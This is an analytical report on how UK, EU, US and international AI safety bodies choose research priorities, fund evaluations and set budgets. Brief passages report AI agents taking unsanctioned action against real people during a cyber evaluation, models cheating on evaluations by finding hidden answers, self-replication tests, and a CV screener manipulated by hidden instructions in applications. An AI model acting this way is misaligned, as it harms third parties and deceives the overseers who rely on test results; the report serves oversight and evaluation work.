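Biased hiring software is a weaker candidate for AISI research. If such software screened 500,000 qualified women a year and wrongly rejected 4% of them because of their sex, it would harm 20,000 women, so the harm would be widespread. People can disagree about whether it is severe, but it doesn't threaten national security. The stronger objection is that the harm doesn't require advanced AI, since a simple formula fitted to an employer's past decisions can reproduce the same bias. A regulator that can demand an employer's records is also probably better placed to deal with it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot even compel companies to share their models.

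Manipulation by chatbots is the hardest of the three to judge. A chatbot that talks one customer into an expensive phone contract does little harm, but AISI worries that AI could manipulate large groups and cause "large-scale social instability". AISI wants to find out whether more advanced models manipulate people more effectively, so it has to start the research before it knows whether the risk meets the criterion. Universities can run persuasion experiments without government help. The best argument for having a public body do this research is that companies have little reason to publish evidence that their own chatbots manipulate people.

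AISI studies cyberattack and manipulation. It does not focus on bias, partly because of the criteria and partly because ministers had ruled bias out three months before the agenda appeared.

### The agenda and its unpublished part

AISI's six risk areas are:

- cyber misuse, in which people use AI to attack computer systems;
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could help with both medicine and weapons;
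- criminal misuse, such as fraud;
- autonomous systems that take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight;
- societal resilience, which covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and public services;
- human influence, which includes manipulation, deception and emotional dependence on chatbots.

Two further lines of work apply to every area. The first is the science of evaluations, AISI's research on test methods. The second is capabilities post-training, in which researchers try to get a model's best performance out of it before anyone judges what it can do. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks with plain instructions, and 55 with better instructions and suitable software tools. An official who saw only the first result would underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

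AISI says in the agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It gives no details on dual-use science, with good reason, since a precise account of where models help most with a biological weapon would be useful to someone trying to build one. But outsiders cannot check whether the secret work meets the published criteria, or what share of AISI's staff works on it. In October 2026, however, AISI did publish two studies of AI tools for biology.

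The AI Security Institute (AISI) called its May 2025 research agenda a snapshot, but it has not published a newer one, and its home page still linked to that version in October 2026. That month AISI also set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes these as guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate models. The guidance doesn't replace the research agenda.

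AISI's publications better show what it has done since. Of the posts it published between January and late October 2026, ten have "cyber" in the title, two are labelled "Human Influence", and none mentions bias or discrimination in the title. Titles are a crude measure and omit secret work, but the pattern fits the criteria. AISI has also set priorities in response to events. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI then changed the security of its tests and investigated why one of the models had behaved that way.

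### From a harm to a test

A worry such as "AI will help criminals attack hospitals" is too vague to test. AISI makes it specific through threat modelling, which means working out who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what they would need. For cyberattacks the method has roughly four steps:

1. **Describe a harmful scenario.** AISI does this with the NCSC and other security partners. In one possible scenario, a gang with little technical skill locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom.
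2. **List the capabilities needed.** To help the gang, a model might have to gather information about the hospital's network, find a flaw in it and write malicious software. AISI also estimates how much expertise a person would need to get this help from the model.
3. **Build tasks that test each capability.** The tasks get harder, up to roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations.
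4. **Compare the results with people.** A model that completes a task in which specialists usually fail is more worrying than one that completes a student exercise.

The last step was still partly a plan in 2025. AISI intended to calibrate its cyber tasks against human results, and to compare less skilled people using an AI model with similar people using only the internet. Without the internet group, researchers might credit the model with help that a search engine already provides.

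Breaking an attack into steps also shows which capabilities matter most. Suppose the gang has to complete four steps, and its chances of completing each one it reaches are 80%, 50%, 5% and 60%. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 1.2%. If one new model raises the chances for the three easier steps to 95%, 90% and 90%, the overall chance rises to only 3.8%. If a second model raises only the chance for the hardest step, from 5% to 50%, the overall chance rises to 12%. A tester who averaged the four scores would think the first model more dangerous. AISI wants to identify these bottlenecks, and it would make sense to build the most careful tests for them.

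Automated tasks often underestimate what a model can do, so AISI also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly to see how far it can get and how little human help it needs. Results can also overstate a model's ability, for example when it passes a task by finding the answer in a badly hidden file instead of using the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

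For autonomous systems there may be no criminal to model, so AISI borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. AISI then splits a dangerous ability into smaller ones and tests them separately. Its benchmark for whether a model could copy itself across the internet has 50 tasks. A model that fails at the whole job may already manage most of the parts, so these tests give officials some warning.

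Threat modelling suits harms that happen in a sequence of steps. It is much less useful for a harm that builds up slowly, such as doctors losing the habit of checking an AI system's advice. Nobody intends that harm, and no single task would reveal it. To study societal resilience, AISI planned to collect data on how people use AI and to conduct interviews, case studies and field observations. This work takes longer and rarely produces a clear pass or fail, so an institute that judged its teams by how many tests they built would tend to neglect it.

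### Three grant programmes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three main programmes for outside researchers. The details come mainly from its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, its *Grants* page and its page on *The Alignment Project*.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the services and infrastructure that use AI | Answer urgent open questions in AI safety and security | Make AI systems reliably do what people intend |
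| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Total | At most £4 million | £5 million | £27 million |
| Projects announced | 20, in April 2025 | None by late October 2026 | 60, in February 2026 |

More than 300 teams applied for the Systemic Safety Grants. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel judged those on merit and potential impact. AISI itself then chose 20, but it has not explained why it preferred them to others that the panel liked.

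The outside projects cover a broader range of topics than AISI's own agenda. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads a project on how workplaces can counter AI risks. Other teams are studying AI in judicial decisions, the privacy risks of smart wearable devices, and models that can work out where someone took a photograph. A defence official would consider few of these to be security problems.

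AISI said the projects would produce "crucial insights" over the following 12 months. By late October 2026, almost 19 months later, its list of updates had no post on the programme's overall findings. The teams may well have published their own papers, but a minister deciding whether to repeat the programme would have to search for them.

AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Raywood's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Eligible universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and those shortlisted developed a full proposal with a member of AISI's research staff. They had to seek the grant for research that "would not otherwise occur".

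That rule directly addresses crowding out, and it can change which project is the better choice. Suppose one team has an 80% chance of success but a 70% chance of finding the money elsewhere. A grant adds only 24 percentage points to the chance that the work gets done. Another team has a 40% chance of success and only a 10% chance of other funding, so the same grant adds 36 points and is a better use of public money, even though the proposal looks weaker. But reviewers have to guess at these figures, and every applicant has a reason to claim that nobody else would pay.

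The payment terms disadvantage small organisations. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A charity with a one-year, £200,000 project would have to cover about £17,000 for the first month before it received any money.

Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's notice service. AISI announced the winners of its other two programmes in its updates, but had not done so for this one as of late October 2026.

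The Alignment Project, the largest programme, pays for research on getting AI systems to follow human intentions and avoid harmful side effects. It mostly funds remedies, though many projects will need new measurements to show whether the remedies work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A later AISI page describes the £27 million as money awarded in the first round, which would make the average grant about £450,000 across the 60 projects.

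AISI now lists 15 partners. They include Canadian and Australian government institutes, British public research funders, charities and investors, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) arranged the programme's agenda by academic discipline, which is unusual. *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. It then lists questions for particular fields under these goals. AISI wants to attract good researchers from many subjects, and it reasons that a mathematician is more likely to respond to a mathematical question than to a general appeal for help with AI safety.

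The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds research questions by drafting a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looking for places where evidence is missing. According to the institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, many of these gaps can become well-defined problems within existing fields.

One example is debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides which is right. A dishonest system may be able to quickly produce an argument whose flaw an honest system would take far too long to find. Suppose writing the argument takes n² steps and refuting it takes 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. At n = 10, writing takes 100 steps and refuting takes about 1,000, but at n = 30, writing takes 900 steps and refuting takes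 about a billion. A specialist in complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, could work on this problem without ever having trained a language model.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 based on their relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed full proposals, and 60 succeeded. The winners come from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

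The outside researchers come from many disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Most of these projects are too new to have results, and theoretical work may take years to influence how anyone builds a model.

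Computer Weekly reports that a third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board. There is no evidence that Bengio took part in that decision, and such overlaps are common in a small field. Contributions from AI companies raise a similar question about influence, since OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total. AISI could answer both questions by publishing who made the decisions, who recused themselves, and how much say the funders had.

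In February AISI said the next round would open in summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who moved into alignment from another field because of the first round may therefore have no obvious place to apply for funding for the second stage of their work.

### Severe harms and everyday harms

When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they also narrowed what it would study. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that AISI would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

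The most detailed objection came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. He accepted that governments have to deal with national security, but warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). His examples were inequality, jobs and the environment. He also argued that the public might turn against AI if the government ignored bias, and cited scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the decision a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

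The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the new emphasis for security reasons. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses that endanger the defence and intelligence agencies that adopt them. On this view, a closer partnership with the military could increase some of the risks that AISI is supposed to study.

In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that the institute's new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with what Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, promised, which was that it would explore all the risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. But none of the posts in AISI's list from before the name change has "bias" in its title, so Kyle seems to have dropped a promise more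 than a large body of published research.

AISI has not limited its research to national security, which Birtwistle feared it might do. Its societal resilience work, which it described as new for 2025, includes overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and harm to people's health from unreliable answers. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of AI and productivity at work that it ran with a government unit on the future of work. Its researchers on human influence want to know whether people who take a chatbot's advice about health or careers end up better or worse off.

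AISI's research areas conspicuously omit bias. AISI says that its work on societal resilience concentrates on sectors with the greatest effect on people's lives, especially where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". Job applicants screened by software fit that description well, so AISI could have included hiring bias in its existing research areas if ministers had wanted it to.

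The government replies that others already do this work. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and to his department's work on AI assurance. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that an employer has the same legal duties whether it uses AI or a much simpler statistical method, and that equality law covers private employers as well as public ones. Britain's equality regulator oversees that law, and the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that its remit covers any use of personal data. The government is therefore right that the law already applies to hiring software and that regulators are responsible for enforcing it.

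It is less certain whether regulators can do the job. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Narayan acknowledged that in most areas regulators check compliance only after a system is in use. They may then depend on complaints, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell whether the software treats a whole group unfairly.

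Regulators need a way to measure whether a program discriminates. Suppose a regulator submits 500 applications to a screening program twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. The decision changes for 40 applications, and 30 of those are rejected only under the woman's name. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided split, so the regulator has good evidence that names affect the result. But the test would miss a program that ignores names and marks people down for career breaks, which women take more often. Designing a test that catches both is a problem in measurement science, and AISI employs people who are good at such problems. The government's reply therefore settles who enforces the law but leaves open who develops the methods they need.

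The reply was also incomplete on chatbots. Narayan told the committee that some might fall outside the Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content online. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, by May 2026 ministers had taken powers in another Act to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules.

There is still a reasonable case for a narrow institute. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, and time they spend studying hiring software is time away from work on biological weapons, which few other organisations have the clearance to do. A university can study hiring software without access to secret information. Ministers can also fund research on everyday subjects elsewhere. In October 2026, for example, they announced £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

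AISI could help without taking on bias as a research area. Narayan said AISI already talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and a few of AISI's test-design specialists could advise the equality regulator in the same way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies, and advising the regulator would be a fairly cheap way to start.

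## How do the European Union and international bodies decide what to measure?

No law specifies what AISI must measure, so it can leave hiring software to others. In the European Union, the AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life.

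Suppose a CV-screening program agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of CVs. Agreement falls to 81% when applicants use an unusual page layout, and the program shortlists 40% of unqualified applicants who add invisible text telling it to rank them first. These figures measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity respectively, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a threshold for any of them, so the employer can't tell from the law whether they are "appropriate".

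Under Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act, the Commission is to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". The European Commission's *Recital 74* page connects this to EU law on measuring instruments. An inspector can check a shop's scales with a 1 kg reference weight, but there is no comparable standard for checking an AI system that assesses job applicants, and experienced recruiters often disagree about who is suitable.

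Article 15(2) requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks but sets no budget or deadline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines how hard the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions will be to apply, partly to inform those benchmarks.

### Requirements that came before the standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates when companies had to start meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The original dates were August 2026 for most systems and August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Legislators' reasons included the slow creation of national authorities and delays to the technical standards that companies needed to show them how to comply. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026),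 the regulation made the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption in June 2024.

The main dates are now:

- **2 August 2025:** duties on providers of general-purpose models began.
- **2 August 2026:** most transparency duties began.
- **2 December 2027:** the requirements begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software.
- **2 August 2028:** they begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

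The postponement covers all of Article 15, as the dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page show. The Commission's duty to encourage benchmarks will therefore begin on the same day that the first companies must meet the requirements those benchmarks are for. The Commission can start earlier, and legislators want supporting measures ready in time, but it would have made more sense for the Commission's duty to begin two or three years before the companies' duty.

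The same regulation created a new measurement problem. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the images. Suppose testers try 5,000 prompts designed to get round a filter, and ten succeed. The success rate is 0.2%, but anyone who learns one of the ten may be able to reuse it. Somebody has to work out whether to judge the safeguard by its low failure rate or by the chance that a successful prompt can be reused.

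Legislators also removed an obstacle to measuring discrimination. Testing whether hiring software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group usually requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. Now employers that use these systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, can do so too if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. The new provision permits this testing but doesn't require it.

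### Deciding which models pose a systemic risk

The AI Office has had less time, because the amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could significantly harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

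The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, studied the question and concluded that it needed more scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports. According to the European Commission (2025), their work also informed its guidelines for providers.

One of the six reports, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), is about benchmarks that test for harmful behaviour. Vanschoren found them less mature than tests of general ability. Safety benchmarks for cybersecurity are quite advanced, but those for manipulation are at an early stage. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many cover only a very specific problem. Many also contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

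Vanschoren recommends testing in tiers, with expensive safety evaluations only for models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. Suppose there are 40 models, a basic test costs €10,000 and a full evaluation costs €500,000. Fully evaluating every model would cost €20 million. If all 40 take the basic test and only six need a full evaluation, the total is €3.4 million. Vanschoren acknowledges, in discussing capability tests, that a model with modest general ability can still be dangerous in one respect. The first tier could miss such a model unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

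### Buying the missing tests

The AI Office decided to pay contractors to develop tests, through a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The legal basis, according to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* notice, is the set of articles that let officials monitor providers, evaluate models and demand changes.

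The tender has six lots. Four match the risks that providers of the riskiest models must always assess under the EU's code of practice: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth is for software and methods to test AI agents. The funding for manipulation tests can be traced back to the law. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks, and the code names manipulation as one of them. Few good tests for it exist, so the AI Office is paying for new ones.

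For each of the five risks, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm might happen and set thresholds for concern. The contractors develop tests that are private to the Commission and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also brief officials on new developments and can run red teaming or uplift studies on request.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, with two partners and three subcontractors. If the six lots were equal, this one would be worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, which might pay for four or five specialists across all six organisations.

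One of the partners, SecureBio, had already won a CAISI contract for similar work on biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). A shared supplier could make European and American results easier to compare, but any gap in its methods could affect both governments. The winner of the sociotechnical lot had helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The sociotechnical project runs until the end of 2028.

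### Grants for open research

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to develop evaluations. A government can build them itself, work with contractors, give grants to outside researchers, or leave them to AI companies. The EU uses both grants and contractors. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, held a competition for new ways to assess general-purpose AI, partly to support the AI Office.

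| | AI Office contracts | Horizon Europe grants |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €9.08 million in six lots | €7 million for two projects |
| Who chooses the questions | The AI Office | Applicants, within three broad areas |
| Who gets the results | Mainly the Commission | Normally everyone |
| Timing | At least two lots began work in early 2026 | Applications closed in October 2025 |

The EU competition covered three areas, according to CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* page: forecasting new capabilities, assessing those with a large economic impact or potential for misuse, and explaining the mechanisms behind them. An interpretability researcher could therefore apply without having to show, as AI Forge expects applicants to, that the work would help a military operator. The competition was open only to organisations in EU member states and eight other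 countries, including Canada, South Korea and the UK, so American universities could not take part.

The competition attracted 28 proposals, and reviewers judged 20 of them good enough to fund. Funding all 20 would have cost €75.2 million, more than ten times the €7 million budget, according to Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* page. The Commission chose two. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15, and the cut-off for funding was 14.5, so a small difference between reviewers could have changed the result. The budget was about 5% of a wider €132 million call, which included €30 million for better ways to train general-purpose models.

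Ideal-ist estimates that the grant agreements were due by June 2026, only two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office, which the grants were meant to help, had to begin enforcement without the researchers' results, though their work can still improve later tests.

### How much testing to demand

Staff at the AI Office and the JRC have also proposed a way to choose among tests, based on proportionality, the principle in EU law that a public measure should not impose more of a burden than its purpose justifies. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes their three steps. Officials first ask whether a test provides enough information about a particular risk. They then look for a less burdensome test that is about as informative. Finally, they weigh the information against the burden.

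Suppose three tests could show whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus. An automated quiz costs €20,000 and would identify 60% of dangerous models. A test by expert biologists costs €200,000 and would identify 85%, and a laboratory study costs €2 million and would identify 86%. The second step rules out the laboratory study, because the expert test would identify almost as many dangerous models at a tenth of the price. The third step is to decide whether catching another 25% of dangerous models is worth the extra €180,000, which it probably is for a risk this serious.

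Officials rarely have such figures, which is why the paper recommends that people who develop evaluations record how effective and burdensome they are. The method also makes it easier to see who bears the burden. A test that places little burden on the AI Office may still require a company to hand over sensitive data or give outsiders access to its systems.

### The international network

The EU also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which sets its own agenda. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

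The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting hosted by CAISI in San Diego in early December 2025, and the UK became coordinator. The British government described the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

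Members have also run joint tests, in which several institutes give the same models the same tasks in different languages. Suppose an automated grader finds that a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 80 of them in Kiswahili. The model's safeguards may be weaker in Kiswahili, or the grader may misread Kiswahili replies. If Kiswahili speakers check the replies and find that the grader mistook ten polite refusals for help, the real gap is 5 percentage points. An institute in London or Washington might struggle to find enough qualified speakers of every language, but a network with members in Africa, Asia and Europe can divide the work.

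### What members agreed in San Diego

The discussions in San Diego concentrated on automated evaluation. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- say what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- publish enough for others to repeat it;
- choose between testing a model's best performance and its performance in expected use;
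- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few researchers would object to any of these, and several overlap with the questions on CAISI's own list. They are still useful to a new institute, which can cite them when a company provides only a score.

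The members left five questions open, including what evaluators should prioritize when money and time are short, how much they should publish about dangerous capabilities, and how flexible a report template should be. The members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but did not agree on how.

The fifth question was whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how the thing a test measures could lead to harm. AISI builds its cyber tests from risk models, and the AI Office requires its contractors to produce them. But some participants in San Diego pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. For instance, a company that wants to know which AI model writes better code needs a fair comparison, not an attack scenario.

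### From safety to measurement

The question about risk models suggests that the network's priorities changed along with its name. A group of safety institutes would be expected to start from possible harms, but a measurement network can give equal attention to a test of coding ability.

Governments also describe the network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as the foundation of progress. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American aims are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both governments can support better error bars without agreeing on which AI systems are too dangerous to release, so the narrower focus on measurement probably makes cooperation easier.

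The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also reflects the narrower focus. It leaves out safeguard testing and covers automated tests, which the network chose because new evaluators will probably run them first. The guide still offers practical advice that suits any purpose, such as always using the same graders and scoring rules when comparing models.

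The change is limited, because members still study severe risks at home. But for an official deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, the network's work is more helpful for judging how reliable a score is than for setting the score that should stop a release.

### Singapore, Canada and France

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have since written about the questions left open in San Diego. Their choice of subject shows what each institute wanted to contribute, though it is weaker evidence of national priorities than a budget would be.

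Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems. It recommends realistic environments, representative data, and measures of both the result and how the system reached it. Singapore had already published a starter kit for companies that test applications built on language models. The network's guide cites the kit when it explains that a hiring tool's purpose determines which score matters.

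Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong candidates. One screening program shortlists 150 people, including 95 of the strong candidates, and another shortlists 70, including 65 of them. The first program misses fewer strong candidates, but the second wastes less of the interviewers' time because 93% of its shortlist is strong, compared with 63% for the first. An employer could not use a test of the underlying language model to decide which program to buy.

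Canada's institute argues for being as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. Outsiders could then judge whether a secret test was well designed, which they cannot do for the unpublished part of AISI's agenda.

France's institute advises evaluators to set priorities by starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change it. If a ministry will buy a translation system whether it scores 70% or 90%, there is little point in paying for a more exact score. The institute also recommends that evaluators start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

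### Legal deadlines and voluntary agreement

A legal duty gives a research project a definite user. A contractor that builds a manipulation test for the AI Office knows who will use it and which powers the result might support. A network guide has no definite user until somebody chooses to adopt it.

The law can also push officials to act earlier. The AI Office's 2025 tender included a contract lot for testing AI agents. The network largely left agents out of its July 2026 guide and is only now turning to them, although companies already use agents for long and complicated tasks.

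Legislators can set a deadline more easily than they can make researchers meet it. The standards for the high-risk requirements are late, so people are waiting longer for protection, and companies that prepared early have gained little from it. The duties on general-purpose models carry a different risk, because officials are enforcing them while the tests are still immature. An official who needs a threshold this year may choose whatever is easiest to measure, and companies will then design their models to meet it.

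The contracts could also fix the questions too early. The five risk categories will shape the AI Office's work until about the end of 2028, and a danger that emerges in 2027 might not fit any of them. Officials will have some room to adapt through the on-demand studies and regular briefings if they reserve enough money for them.

The EU's code of practice could combine the strengths of both approaches. It requires evaluations of the riskiest models to be reproducible, internally valid (the test itself is sound) and externally valid (the results hold in real conditions). The network's members agreed on similar principles in San Diego, but those principles are not legally binding. If the AI Office accepted the network's methods as one way to satisfy the code, companies would have a reason to use them, and the members could improve them without waiting for the EU to amend a law.

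## How much is spent, and what happens when a government changes course?

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, in a budget that would also cut NSF's funding by more than half. Since 2023 the US government has renamed CAISI twice and changed its purpose, but much of its technical work has continued.

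### CAISI and the rest of NIST

Congress required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science and allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could have met both conditions by spending $60 million on AI, with only $4 million of it on CAISI.

NIST received $56.0 million for AI in 2026 and has requested $73.0 million for 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Almost all of the increase would go to CAISI, which would receive $16 million on top of a base of $11 million. That base is apparently the earlier $10 million plus routine cost adjustments. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million.

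In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) give $28 million for CAISI instead of $27 million. They seem to have added the full $17.0 million increase in AI funding to a base that already included the adjustments.

The extra money would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber security. About $11 million would go to rapid tests of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI that protects "free speech and American values".

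NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, or four without it. By 2029 it expects 12 with the increase and five without. Reports are easy to count, but a target based on their number gives a manager little reason to let a scientist spend a year finding out why a benchmark gives misleading scores, even though that work could improve every later report.

Spending also depends on when NIST commits its money. It received $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million. In 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, partly from earlier years' funds. That was 83% more than it committed in 2025, although its AI budget grew by 10%.

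Within NIST, the administration requested a programme increase only for AI. It proposed cutting fundamental and applied metrology by $52.9 million, more than three times what it would add for AI. Most of that metrology has little to do with chatbots, but NIST's reputation for careful measurement comes from it. In June, Gates and Szakal wrote that the House's version of the budget would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration requested.

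### NSF, DARPA and AISI

NSF requested $655.2 million for AI in 2027, less than it planned to spend in 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request covers AI research in general, so it includes grants for faster ways to train models as well as grants for better tests.

Under the president's request, NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. A research group that applied once a year would win a grant about every 14 years on average, compared with every five or six years now. Congress may well choose a smaller cut. The House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, compared with $8.75 billion in 2026 and $3.96 billion in the president's request, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

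In 2023 NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, to study how to make machine-learning systems reliably safe. The committee's totals are much larger and have no separate line for this subject, so they don't show whether NSF still supports it.

AI Forge gives some idea of the scale of DARPA's work in this field. Six projects at the first-cycle limit of $1.5 million each would cost $9 million, plus computing and access to models. The $9 million is close to CAISI's whole budget for 2026.

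AISI put its own funding at £66 million a year in 2025, several times what CAISI receives. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff. NIST's entire AI programme, including CAISI, had the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in 2026.

| Body or programme | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | Model tests, research and guidelines |
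| NIST's other AI work | About $46 million in 2026 and in the 2027 request | Measurement research, standards and evaluation programmes |
| NSF | $655.2 million requested for 2027 | AI research of every kind |
| AI Forge | $9 million for six projects at the limit | An illustration of project costs, excluding computing |
| AISI | £66 million a year in 2025 | The institute's own funding |

### Why the totals do not add up

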